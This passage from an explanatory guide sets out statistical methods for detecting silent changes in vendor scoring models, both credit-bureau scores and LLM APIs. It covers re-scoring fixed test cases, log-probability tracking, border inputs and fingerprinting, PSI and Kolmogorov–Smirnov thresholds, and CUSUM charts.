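Re-scoring a fixed set of cases helps detect a change at the vendor by ruling out other causes. Suppose a lender sends its vendor the same application on Monday and again on Friday, and the score falls from 671 to 646. A change in the mix of applicants can't explain the fall, because the application is the same. The lender can also rule out its own software if it stores Monday's exact request and resends it on Friday, instead of preparing the application again. If the score comes from a conventional formula, the only remaining explanation is a change at the vendor. A language model's score can also vary by chance, and the lender will find it harder to tell this from a change at the vendor.

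The buyer can also use these cases to test its own software. It prepares the original document again in the usual way and sends the result alongside the stored request. If the stored request keeps its score but the newly prepared one doesn't, the buyer has changed something itself.

### Choosing the cases

Most of the set should be a random sample of past applications, so that it resembles the people the buyer scores. But random samples often miss rare attributes. If one applicant in 500 has a past bankruptcy, about 82% of random samples of 100 contain nobody with one. The buyer should add such cases by hand, along with very short credit histories, incomes of zero and other unusual attributes that matter to the score. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) offers some support for this. In exploratory trials on several versions of language models, tests aimed at particular risks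 uncovered failures that overall measures missed.

Cases near the cut-off show whether a change would alter decisions. If the vendor returns a number, these cases are no better than others for detecting the change itself, since a five-point fall is as visible at 780 as at 661. If the vendor returns only a grade from A to E, cases near a grade boundary are essential, because a five-point fall can change the grade only in cases within five points of a boundary.

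The Equifax fault is a good reason to include attributes that depend on the date. A file with fixed dates gets older, so its correct score may change. The buyer can keep the correct score the same by setting dates relative to the day of the test, so that, for example, the oldest account always opened ten years ago. If the vendor's code has frozen the date, it will calculate a lower age for the account, and the score may fall.

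An employer should submit its test CVs to a vacancy that no real candidate can see. Otherwise an invented candidate might take a real one's place on a shortlist.

### How many cases a conventional score needs

For a conventional formula the buyer compares scores exactly and treats a difference of even one point as a change. Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of applicants, and the buyer has *n* test cases drawn at random. One case escapes the fault with probability $1-p$. If the cases are independent, all of them escape with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of catching the fault is

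$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Share of applicants affected | 25 cases | 100 cases | 150 cases | 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 53% | 95% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | 78% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 14% | 39% |

The fault in the running example affects 3% of applicants, so 100 cases give a 95% chance of catching it and 150 give 99%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* cases, where *p* is the share of applicants affected. A fault that affects one applicant in 1,000 would take 3,000 cases, but hand-picking them can greatly reduce that number. For example, if one applicant in 500 has a bankruptcy and the fault corrupts half of those files, it affects one applicant in 1,000, and ten hand-picked bankruptcy cases would catch it 99.9% of the time.

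Ignoring small score differences would be a mistake. Equifax's fault changed about 12% of mortgage scores, but fewer than 1% of all mortgage scores changed by more than 20 points. A lender that re-scored 100 random files and ignored changes of 20 points or less would have had at most a 63% chance of noticing the fault.

The formula overstates the buyer's chances when cases resemble each other. An employer might write ten CVs and make ten versions of each by changing the name. If a fault depends on work history, the 100 CVs count as only ten cases, and the chance of catching a 3% fault is only 26%. Scoring the same 100 cases every day for a month is also less likely to catch a fault than scoring 3,000 different cases. If none of the 100 has the attribute that the fault affects, repeated runs will usually miss it. The buyer should therefore replace a few cases each month, after scoring each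 new one long enough to have a baseline.

Repeating the tests does help when a fault depends on which server handles the request. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to one model. A buyer that sends all its tests in one burst could miss the faulty servers, so it should spread the tests over the day.

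The baseline also has to be correct. If the buyer first scores its cases during a fault at the vendor, the wrong scores become the baseline, and re-scoring will flag the vendor's repair instead of the fault.

### How often to run the test, and what it costs

Scoring a fifth of the cases each day is better than scoring all of them every fifth day. Both schedules use the same number of scores, and both give a lender with 100 cases a 95% chance of catching a 3% fault within five days. If the lender scores all 100 at once, it waits three days on average for the next test. If it scores 20 a day, it has a 46% chance of catching the fault on the first day and a 70% chance by the second, and when it catches the fault within five days, it does so in just under two days on average. Since the fault wrongly refuses ten people a day, catching it about a day sooner spares about ten people.

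At $2 a score, re-scoring 20 cases a day costs $14,600 a year, or 2% of what the lender in the running example pays for its scores. Re-scoring all 100 daily would cost $73,000 a year. The three-week fault cost that lender $168,000 in reviews and payments, so the smaller program would roughly pay for itself if it caught one such fault early every ten years. The lender can add full runs when they are most likely to help, such as after an announced release or at the turn of the year.

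### Why identical requests to a language model differ

Exact comparison fails with a language model because its score for the same CV can vary with the other requests in the batch, even at temperature zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but the buyer doesn't choose the batch.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt on a small open-weight model. Batching eight identical copies of the prompt changed the answer, but three larger batches did not. One prompt is not enough to show how often this happens.

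Caching is another cause, and a fixed test set is especially likely to trigger it. A server may store its work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when another request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines the resulting differences with every request running alone, which rules out batching as the cause. It also cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

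Vendors could make testing easier by offering exact repeatability for test requests. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that most requests don't need it, and that a service could reserve it for those that do, such as regression tests (tests for faults introduced by an update). The buyer could then compare a language model's scores exactly. But the buyer's test requests would run differently from real applicants' requests, so the tests might miss a fault in the ordinary service. For now, most buyers have to collect several answers before and after a suspected change and check whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

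### Tracking log-probabilities

Some services return the logarithms of the model's highest token probabilities along with the answer. These log-probabilities carry far more information than the chosen token. If a token's probability falls from 61% to 58%, the model will usually still choose it, but the log-probability will show the drop.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned this into a very cheap test:

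1. Send a short prompt, such as the letter "x", and ask for one token of output with its log-probabilities. Repeat this *N* times to form a baseline. Their laboratory tests used ten responses.
2. Collect another *N* responses later.
3. List all *m* tokens that appear in either group. If a response omits one of them, give it the lowest log-probability in that response, because its true value can't be higher.
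4. Average each token's log-probability within each group, and call the averages $a_i$ and $b_i$ for token *i*. The test statistic is the average distance between them:

$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|a_i-b_i|$$

5. Pool all the responses, split them at random into two groups of *N* and calculate *S* again. Repeat this many times. The *p*-value is the share of random splits that give an *S* at least as large as the real one.

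The last step is a permutation test. If nothing has changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should often produce a difference as large as the observed one.

Suppose three tokens have baseline averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −2.90, and later averages of −0.54, −1.10 and −3.07. The distances are 0.04, 0.10 and 0.17, so *S* is about 0.10. If 4 of 1,000 random splits reach that value, *p* is 0.004.

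A buyer that runs the test repeatedly needs a strict threshold. Testing once a day at *p* < 0.05 would produce about 18 false alarms a year, while *p* < 0.001 would produce about one every three years. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that fewer false alarms have to be weighed against slower detection.

To measure how accurately log-probability tracking detects changes, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models, some with barely noticeable changes. They compared the method with two others. One compares accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other, model equality testing, compares longer written answers.

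| Method | Accuracy (AUC) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher value than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The uncertainty ranges for the top two methods overlap, so the main argument for log-probability tracking is its lower cost. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one response to each prompt per hour, so ten new responses take ten hours to collect. Log-probability tracking was also very sensitive to some changes. It reliably detected the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights, whereas model equality testing did so only when half were removed.

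The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (a model as served by a particular provider) from ten providers hourly for more than four months. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or roughly 0.9 per endpoint per year. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of them, so buyers can't rely on public weights as a sign that a hosted model is stable.

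No provider confirmed any of these changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The survey found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This doesn't contradict Facchini's evidence that a pinned OpenAI model changed over a year, because the survey's threshold was very high and most of the year Facchini studied came after the survey. A day-to-day comparison can also miss gradual changes, so a buyer should compare new responses with both its original baseline and the previous day's responses.

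The main obstacle is limited access to the model. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began requiring at least 16 tokens of output, which makes a one-token test more expensive. An employer that rents a CV screener usually can't send a test input such as the letter "x" to the underlying model.

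### Services that return only text

Model equality testing requires only the model's answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from two sources and counted the positions at which pairs of answers matched. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, the sources probably differ. The test caught a typical alteration, such as compressing the model, 77% of the time. Using it in the summer of 2024, they found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models did not behave like the weights Meta had published. A buyer can use the test to compare the same service on two dates. Its advantage is that it works with any prompt, including a real CV.

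A cheaper method, B3IT by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, looks for prompts on which the model's two most likely tokens are nearly tied, which they call border inputs. At temperature zero, rounding determines which of the two tokens the model returns, and the answers may split half and half. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and nearly all the answers become the same. On prompts where one token is clearly the most likely, the answer stays the same even after a small change.

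To find border inputs, the buyer sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples five of them 50 times each to form a baseline, and later sends each one three times per test. Three answers to an evenly split prompt will all agree one time in four, so agreement on one prompt is weak evidence of a change. The chance of agreement on all five is about one in 1,000.

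In laboratory tests, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly testing that cost $2.20 a year. The next-best method that used only text reached 0.61 at the same cost. Chauvin and colleagues then tested 53 mostly cheap endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, they found border inputs at 78% of them. Border inputs are specific to a model, so the buyer may have to search for new ones after each change.

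A third approach keeps the same prompts throughout. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send 800 short requests and convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. The full collection is the service's fingerprint. For each prompt, they compare old answers *X* with new answers *Y* using the energy distance:

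$$E=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

Here $X'$ and $Y'$ are further answers from the same periods. The distance is zero if the old and new answers follow the same distribution, and it grows as the distributions become more different. A permutation test gives a *p*-value for each new fingerprint, and the system adds up the evidence over time, so a small change can eventually raise an alarm.

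When Leshin and colleagues changed the model, its version, its numerical precision or the serving software, the next hourly fingerprint detected the change. They needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025, the hosting firm Parasail confirmed that one alarm had followed a switch of hardware provider after a machine failed. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every fingerprint set off an alarm, so a buyer there would learn little from another alarm. The researchers run the monitoring service themselves, so independent tests would be useful.

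Simple questions can be enough if the buyer mainly wants to know whether the vendor has swapped the whole model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 recent models to choose from lists of letters, numbers or colors. Models differ in which options they choose most often, and 250 answers were enough to detect nearly all swaps. An audit cost less than five cents for each of the four models they priced, including gpt-6-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Small changes to the standing instructions also sometimes raised an alarm when the model was the same.

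In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) tested 165 models with similar questions and got an error rate of 7.3%, counting false alarms and missed swaps equally. At that rate, a daily test would raise about 27 false alarms a year. Bruckner had to exclude models that always reason in hidden text before answering, because their first token is invisible. B3IT failed on two endpoints for the same reason.

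### From a changed model to changed decisions

None of these alarms shows that a decision has changed. Parasail's new hardware may have made no difference to any customer. When Gao and colleagues compared services on programming tasks, the measured distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. The tests can also miss a change that affects scores, because a vendor could rewrite its scoring instructions or its software for reading CVs without changing the underlying model's answer to "x".

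The buyer therefore has to re-score realistic cases after every alarm, and on a regular schedule even without one. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure, the share of cases whose outcome differs between two versions:

$$D=\Pr[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome for case *x* under version *t*, such as interview or reject. If the value is above zero, someone should read the cases whose outcomes changed, though some changes may be improvements because an update can correct mistakes. The measure misses any change that doesn't affect the outcome, so a lender should also compare prices and reasons for refusal.

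With a language model, the buyer needs to know how large *D* is when nothing has changed. Suppose an employer scores 200 CVs twice on the same day and gets a different decision for 8 of them. After an alarm, it scores them again, and 21 decisions differ from the original ones. If 17 of those changed from interview to reject and only 4 changed the other way, chance is an unlikely explanation, because random changes would go in both directions about equally.

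Repeated scoring can also identify which CVs' scores have changed. If repeated scores of the same CV have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the employer averages ten scores from before and ten from after, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points ($3\sqrt{2/10}$). The employer could flag any CV whose average moves by more than four standard deviations, or 5.4 points. With 200 unchanged CVs, this threshold would cause a false alarm in about one run in 80. If a fault lowered the scores of 3% of CVs by 8 points, the employer would very probably catch it.

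The test takes 2,000 requests. At gpt-6-sol's September 2026 price, it would cost about $8, assuming 1,500 tokens for each CV and 100 for each answer. A screening vendor that charged 50 cents per CV would bill $1,000 for the same test. An employer using such a vendor could run the full test every quarter and score a smaller set once a week.

### Bans, and vendors that recognize the test

The contract with the vendor should permit testing, but the firm that hosts the model may have its own ban. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI's terms prohibit "competitive analysis or benchmarking". They want regulators to protect good-faith testing, but one condition they suggest is non-commercial intent, which a bank checking the scores it uses might not meet. A buyer without permission to test can still get test cases from its ordinary business. When someone applies twice with the same data,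 the buyer can compare the two scores, as long as the second didn't come from a cache.

A dishonest vendor could also recognize the test and send it to the old model. An hourly request containing only "x" is easy to spot. Bruckner's solution is to rephrase everyday questions for each audit. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a method that avoids recognizable patterns, but it needs a genuine copy of the model on the auditor's own computer, so it works only for models with downloadable weights.

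Realistic test cases are harder for the vendor to recognize, especially if the buyer sends them among real applications from its usual account. But sending the same CV every week also makes it recognizable, and rewording it could change the score. The buyer can keep a second set of cases in reserve and score it only a few times a year. If the reserve set's scores change while the regular set's scores don't, something is handling the regular cases differently. A forgotten cache is a more likely cause than fraud, but the buyer needs to know about either one because the weekly test no longer works.

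### Scores built on a bureau's files

For a bureau score, the closest substitute for re-scoring fixed cases is a set of frozen files, which a contract can require. The files should describe invented people and stay the same except for their dates, which move forward with the calendar. Ordering the scores through the lender's usual connection is safer than letting the bureau run the test, because the bureau might use a separate server that doesn't have the fault. The files should cover rare attributes, and the bureau should return the attributes with each score so the lender can see which one changed. If an industry group or auditor chooses the files, the bureau can't include only easy cases.

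If the bureau refuses, the lender can buy a second bureau's score for some applicants and track the gap between the two scores. Changes in the applicants mostly cancel out, because both bureaus score the same people. But the gap varies a lot from person to person. Suppose it has a standard deviation of 30 points and the lender buys 50 second scores a day. If a fault lowered all of the first bureau's scores by 5 points, the lender would have an 80% chance of detecting it within about six days. The fault in the running example lowers the average by only three quarters of a point, and detecting it with the same probability would take about 250 days.

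Comparing attributes works better. The two bureaus will often agree exactly on the age of a person's oldest account. If one bureau's code stopped updating the current date, its ages would be too low for almost everyone, and the share of exact matches would collapse within weeks, even if most scores had barely changed. The lender would need both bureaus to supply the attribute and define it the same way.

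## Monitoring live scores and finding the cause of a shift

Re-scoring fixed cases can miss a fault that affects only applicants unlike those cases, and it gives no information about who is applying. A buyer should therefore also monitor its real applicants' scores, which costs nothing extra and needs no permission from the vendor. Nesen and colleagues designed their live check at Target to work alongside a fixed set. The live check can catch a change that arrives between runs of the fixed set, which in turn can catch a change that leaves the overall distribution of live scores untouched.

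Live scores are much noisier than scores on fixed cases because the applicants differ every day, so the usual measures miss small faults. Even a clear shift has several possible causes.

### The population stability index

Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI). The buyer divides the range of scores into bands and compares each band's current share of applicants with its share in a reference period:

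$$\text{PSI}=\sum_{i=1}^{B}(p_i-q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here *B* is the number of bands, $q_i$ is the share of reference scores in band *i*, and $p_i$ is the share of current scores in that band. A band whose share stays the same adds nothing. A band that grows from 20% to 25% adds 0.05 × ln(1.25), or about 0.011. A shrinking band also adds a positive amount, because the difference and the logarithm are both negative.

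By convention, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, one from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 means the population has changed materially. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to an example in E. M. Lewis's 1994 book *Introduction to Credit Scoring*. Lewis did not connect them to the number of scores or to any particular size of shift.

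The number of scores matters a great deal, because two samples from an unchanged population never match exactly. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, explain that when nothing has changed, the PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with *B* − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by 1/*N* + 1/*M*. *N* and *M* are the numbers of reference and current scores. The average PSI from chance alone is therefore

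$$(B-1)\left(\frac{1}{N}+\frac{1}{M}\right)$$

An employer that uses ten bands to compare 100 applicants this month with 100 last month should expect a PSI of 9 × 0.02, or 0.18, even if nothing has changed. The table gives the expected PSI for larger samples, again with ten bands.

| Scores in each sample | Average PSI with no drift | Level that chance exceeds 5% of the time | Probability of passing 0.1 with no drift |
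|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | under 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 | under 0.1% |

With 100 scores in each sample, the employer would have to investigate in five out of six stable months. The PSI would exceed 0.25 in nearly one out of five stable months.

Simulations support the formula. In 10,000 comparisons with no drift, Karasan and Hekimoğlu got an average PSI of 0.0183, and the formula gives 0.0180 for 1,000 scores per sample. (The paper gives the sample size as 500, but its figures fit 1,000.) Potgieter and colleagues compared 50 scores with reference shares they treated as exactly known, for which the formula gives an expected PSI of 0.18. The PSI passed 0.25 in 24% of those runs.

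In large samples, a real and lasting shift can stay well inside the "no action" range. With 10,000 scores per sample, the 0.1 threshold is about 30 times the PSI that chance alone rarely exceeds. Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a shift with a true PSI of 0.1, and only 3 in 10,000 samples of 500 scores passed 0.25. This is weak evidence against the 0.25 threshold, because a shift of 0.1 should not pass it, and many of those samples would have landed in the middle range and prompted an investigation.

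A buyer that uses the PSI should replace the usual thresholds with limits calculated for its own sample sizes. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 scores in the smaller sample and at least five expected scores in every band. An empty band makes the PSI infinite. Potgieter and colleagues use a version of the formula that skips empty bands, so if a vendor stopped giving top scores, the top band would add nothing to the total. The buyer should merge very small bands and raise an alarm if a large one suddenly empties, whatever the PSI.

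### Why the running example barely registers

In the running example, a fault lowers the scores of 3% of applicants. Suppose the lender uses five bands that each hold 20% of applicants, and everyone affected drops one band, except those already in the lowest. This exaggerates the fault's effect, since many people could lose 25 points and stay in the same band.

| Band | Reference share | Share during the fault | Contribution to PSI |
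|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 20% | 19.4% | 0.00018 |
| Each of the three middle bands | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Lowest | 20% | 20.6% | 0.00018 |

The PSI is about 0.0004. The middle bands add nothing because each loses as many applicants to the band below as it gains from the band above. With 10,000 scores in each sample, chance alone gives an average PSI of 0.0008, twice the fault's contribution. To bring the PSI to 0.1, the fault would have to push nearly half of the applicants in each band into the band below.

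The approval rate is a better measure for this fault because it counts only movements that change a decision. Suppose the lender wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 69%, using a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it knows its normal rate exactly, it needs

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.70\times0.30}+0.842\sqrt{0.69\times0.31}}{0.01}\right)^2\approx 13{,}000$$

applications, or 13 days' worth. (The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.) A PSI test with a properly calculated limit would take about 33 days, even with the exaggerated fault. If the lender has to estimate its normal approval rate from an earlier period of the same length, it needs about 26 days in each period.

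By day 13, the fault has caused 130 people to be wrongly refused. Running 100 fixed cases once on the first day would have had a 95% chance of catching it.

### What the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test adds

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test avoids the choice of bands. For every possible score *s*, the buyer finds the share of applicants who score *s* or less in the reference period, $F_0(s)$, and the share who do so now, $F_1(s)$. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

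$$D=\max_s|F_1(s)-F_0(s)|$$

*D* depends on the order of the scores, while the PSI would stay the same if the buyer shuffled the bands. If many people each lose a few points, those small drops add up to a visible gap. This helps a lender that sets interest rates by score, because a fault can raise people's rates without moving anyone across the cut-off.

For the running example, however, the test takes longer than the approval rate to reveal the shift. The share of applicants below 660 rises from 30% to 31%, so *D* is about 0.01 if no other gap is larger. Against a known reference, *D* exceeds about 1.36/√*n* by chance only 5% of the time, and this limit does not fall to 0.01 until the lender has about 18,500 scores. The usual limits also assume that few scores are tied. For a score with only a few possible values, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*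 (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how to find the limit by simulating many samples from the reference shares. The paper also notes that the test doesn't suit categories without an order, such as whether someone applied online or at a branch. The lender can use the PSI for those.

Very large samples make the test too sensitive. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 clients goes from 50% to 50.5%, and the test gives a *p*-value of 0.15%, though few lenders would want to investigate such a small change. Potgieter and colleagues compared the methods on portfolios from a South African financial firm, including six comparisons with 10,000 cases each. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected stability in all six, while five needed no action under Lewis's thresholds. The study did not test whether any of the shifts harmed lending decisions, so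 its results don't show which method was right.

They propose testing whether a shift exceeds a tolerable size, rather than whether there is any shift. This is a sensible aim, but the tolerance they recommend shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 cases in 20 bands, it is only about 15 cases per band. A buyer would do better to base the tolerance on how large a shift would matter to its decisions, then work out how long detection will take. For the lender, detecting a fall of half a percentage point in approvals would take about 52 days, four times as long as detecting a fall of a full point.

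### Adding up small daily falls

To use the 13-day test, the lender would have to know which 13 days to examine. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by carrying evidence forward from one day to the next. To detect a fall in approvals, the lender calculates

$$C_t=\max\bigl(0,\;C_{t-1}+(T-K)-x_t\bigr)$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of approvals on day *t*, and *T* is the normal number, 700. *K* is an allowance for ordinary variation, commonly half the fall the lender wants to detect, and here it is 5. A day with fewer than 695 approvals raises the sum, and a day with more lowers it, though never below zero. The lender investigates when the sum passes a limit, which is 60 in this invented example.

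| Day of the fault | Approvals | 695 minus approvals | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 694 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 703 | −8 | 0 |
| 3 | 681 | 14 | 14 |
| 4 | 688 | 7 | 21 |
| 5 | 697 | −2 | 19 |
| 6 | 679 | 16 | 35 |
| 7 | 692 | 3 | 38 |
| 8 | 684 | 11 | 49 |
| 9 | 690 | 5 | 54 |
| 10 | 676 | 19 | 73 |

The sum passes 60 on day 10. No single day looks alarming, since even the lowest count, 676, is only 1.7 standard deviations below normal.

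If approvals vary only by chance, this chart takes about 11 days on average to detect the fault and gives a false alarm about once every five months. With a limit of 100, false alarms come about once every three years, but detection takes about 19 days. The right limit depends on what the lender does after an alarm.

The older alternative is a Shewhart chart, on which the lender judges each day separately. If the lender investigates only when approvals fall three standard deviations below normal, it will take about three months on average to notice this fault. According to SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual page for statistical software, a CUSUM is more efficient for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. The fall of ten approvals a day is within that range, at about 0.7 standard deviations.

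Real approval counts also vary with weekends, advertising and the economy. A lender can allow for this by predicting each applicant's chance of approval and accumulating the differences between predictions and results. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, did this for two bought AI products that read chest X-rays at British hospitals. From each patient's age and sex, they predicted the probability that the product would report a given finding. In a lender's terms, each applicant adds this amount to the sum:

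$$w=y\ln R-\ln(1-p+Rp)$$

Here *p* is the predicted chance of approval, *y* is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and *R* is the change in the odds that the chart should detect. Luis and colleagues set *R* at 0.5 to detect a halving and at 2 to detect a doubling. With *R* at 0.5, refusing someone with a 90% chance of approval adds 0.60 to the sum, while refusing someone with a 10% chance adds only 0.05. The sum therefore rises quickly when strong applicants are refused but barely moves when more weak applicants apply.

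The lender would need a different *R*, because the fault in the running example lowers the odds of approval by only about 5%. On a chart designed to detect a halving of those odds, the sum would keep returning toward zero. The lender should also base its predictions on facts it collects itself, such as income. If it used the bureau's attributes, a fault in those attributes would lower the predictions along with the scores, and the adjustment would hide the fault.

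At the one hospital site where Luis and colleagues could analyze the outputs, the charts signaled a change for four findings across the two products. Neither vendor had updated its model during the study. The signals may reflect patient differences that age and sex don't capture, or they may be due to chance, because the study used many charts without correcting for their number. The method was practical to run, but the study included no known vendor fault, so it couldn't test whether the method would detect one.

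Nesen and colleagues use a simpler check that compares each run with the previous seven days, and the last seven days with the last thirty. A run triggers a warning if the average score, on a scale of 1 to 10, drops by 1.5 points, or if the share of bad recommendations rises by 15 percentage points. A sudden 2-point rise in the average also triggers an alert, because a data fault is more likely than a real improvement of that size. They chose these thresholds by judgment and have not yet measured how quickly the check detects changes. At the lender, a one-point fall in the approval rate would be far below a 15-point threshold.

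Any fault that lasts 30 days also becomes part of a moving baseline, so the buyer should keep a second, fixed baseline from when it last validated the score.

### Missing scores, reasons and groups

Some faults are much easier to see in other records, such as the count of missing scores, than in the scores themselves. Suppose the vendor normally returns no score for 2% of the lender's applicants, or 20 a day, and a fault doubles this to 40. The increase is about 4.5 standard deviations of the daily count, so the lender could notice it the same day. If the lender looked only at the average score, it might see an improvement, because people with unusual or thin files often score low and would no longer be included in the average.

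Reason codes can reveal a fault even when the score still leads to the right decision. Suppose the fault in the running example makes old credit inquiries look recent. Normally, 45 of the lender's 300 refusal letters a day mention recent inquiries. The ten people wrongly refused would also get that reason, as would most of the nine or so affected people whom the lender rightly refuses. The daily count would rise from 45 to about 63, an increase of nearly three standard deviations. A CUSUM on this count would detect the fault within a few days, much sooner than one on approvals.

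The lender should also track approval rates by group, such as region, product, length of credit history and, where the law allows the lender to hold the data, sex and age. Suppose 50 applicants a day have short credit histories, and the lender normally approves half of them. If all ten wrong refusals fall in this group, its approvals drop from 25 to 15 a day, a fall of nearly three standard deviations, while the overall approval rate moves by only one percentage point.

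Group monitoring helps only if the fault is concentrated in particular groups. If the approval rate for people with short histories fell by just one point, like everyone else's, the lender would need about ten months of their applications to detect it. More charts also mean more false alarms. If a lender tests 20 reason codes at the 5% level and the codes vary independently, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm each time, so it needs stricter limits for each chart.

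Where people can overrule the score, the buyer should track how often they do. Loan officers who keep seeing strong applicants with poor scores may notice a fault before any statistical test does. But staff can also get used to accepting the scores. At the second site in the study by Luis and colleagues, the odds that a reader accepted the AI's findings rose by about 8% with each of ten sessions over three months. The study could not establish whether this was justified trust or excessive reliance. In either case, a low rate of overruling is weak evidence that the scores are right.

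### Repayments and other outcomes

None of these measures can show that the scores are accurate. If a bug gave each applicant's score to the next person in the queue, the distribution of scores would be the same, so the PSI would be zero and the approval rate would stay at 70%, even though the scores would be worthless. Fixed cases would probably catch this fault, but they would miss a loss of accuracy caused by a change in the economy, since the vendor's formula would still return the same numbers.

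The lender can find this out only by comparing scores with repayments. The Federal Reserve expects this kind of check, called outcomes analysis, for vendor models too. Du Pisanie and colleagues explain that default usually means three missed payments in a 12-month cycle. If the model predicts that 5% of borrowers will default and the true figure has risen to 6%, the lender needs about 3,100 loans to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It makes that many in under five days if everyone it approves takes the loan, but then has to wait a year for the results. The lender can see missed first payments sooner, but still too late to stop a three-week fault.

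To learn about the people it normally refuses, the lender could approve a small random share of those just below the cut-off and record how they repay. It should analyze the results separately for each version of the score, because an average over two versions can hide a bad one.

Hospitals often learn outcomes sooner, but their own actions can change those outcomes. If a high score leads doctors to treat a patient early and she recovers, the correct warning may look like a false alarm. An employer may wait a year to judge how well its new staff perform, and it never learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

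### Separating the vendor from the other causes

A shift in live scores does not by itself show what caused it. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that enters the market and checks everyone's credit file for marketing. Every potential customer then has an extra inquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. The PSI would rise just as it would if riskier people had started applying.

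The buyer can narrow down the cause of a shift by checking the live scores alongside its fixed cases, the version field in its log and the distributions of the inputs it sends. For a language model, "unchanged" in this table means within the usual random variation.

| Fixed cases | Version served | Inputs | Live scores | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | New | Stable | Shifted | Vendor: a new version |
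| Changed | Same or missing | Stable | Shifted, or too little to notice | Vendor: a silent change |
| Unchanged | Same | One field jumps, often after a software release | Shifted | The buyer's pipeline |
| Unchanged | Same | Several related fields move | Shifted | The population |
| Unchanged | Same | Stable | Shifted briefly, then back to normal | Chance |
| Unchanged | Same | Stable | Shifted and stayed there | Unclear: perhaps a fault that the fixed cases miss, or a change in data the vendor holds |

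The fixed cases are the most informative column if the buyer resends the exact stored requests. The version field is weaker evidence, because a new version can arrive on the day the scores fall without causing the fall.

Changes in the data pipeline and changes in the population are the hardest causes to tell apart, because both alter the inputs. If the median income drops by a factor of twelve overnight, a form has probably started to record monthly pay instead of yearly pay. A population change usually affects several fields in ways that make sense together. For example, a lender that starts advertising to students should see lower ages, lower incomes and shorter credit histories. The buyer should check each field separately because shifts in two of them can cancel out in the average score. Even when the population is the cause, the buyer may have to act, as hospitals learned when the pandemic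 changed the mix of patients their sepsis models scored.

Several causes can occur at once, so one matching row does not rule out the others. If the scores have fallen by more than the fixed cases can explain, the buyer should keep looking for other causes.

### Re-scoring last month's inputs

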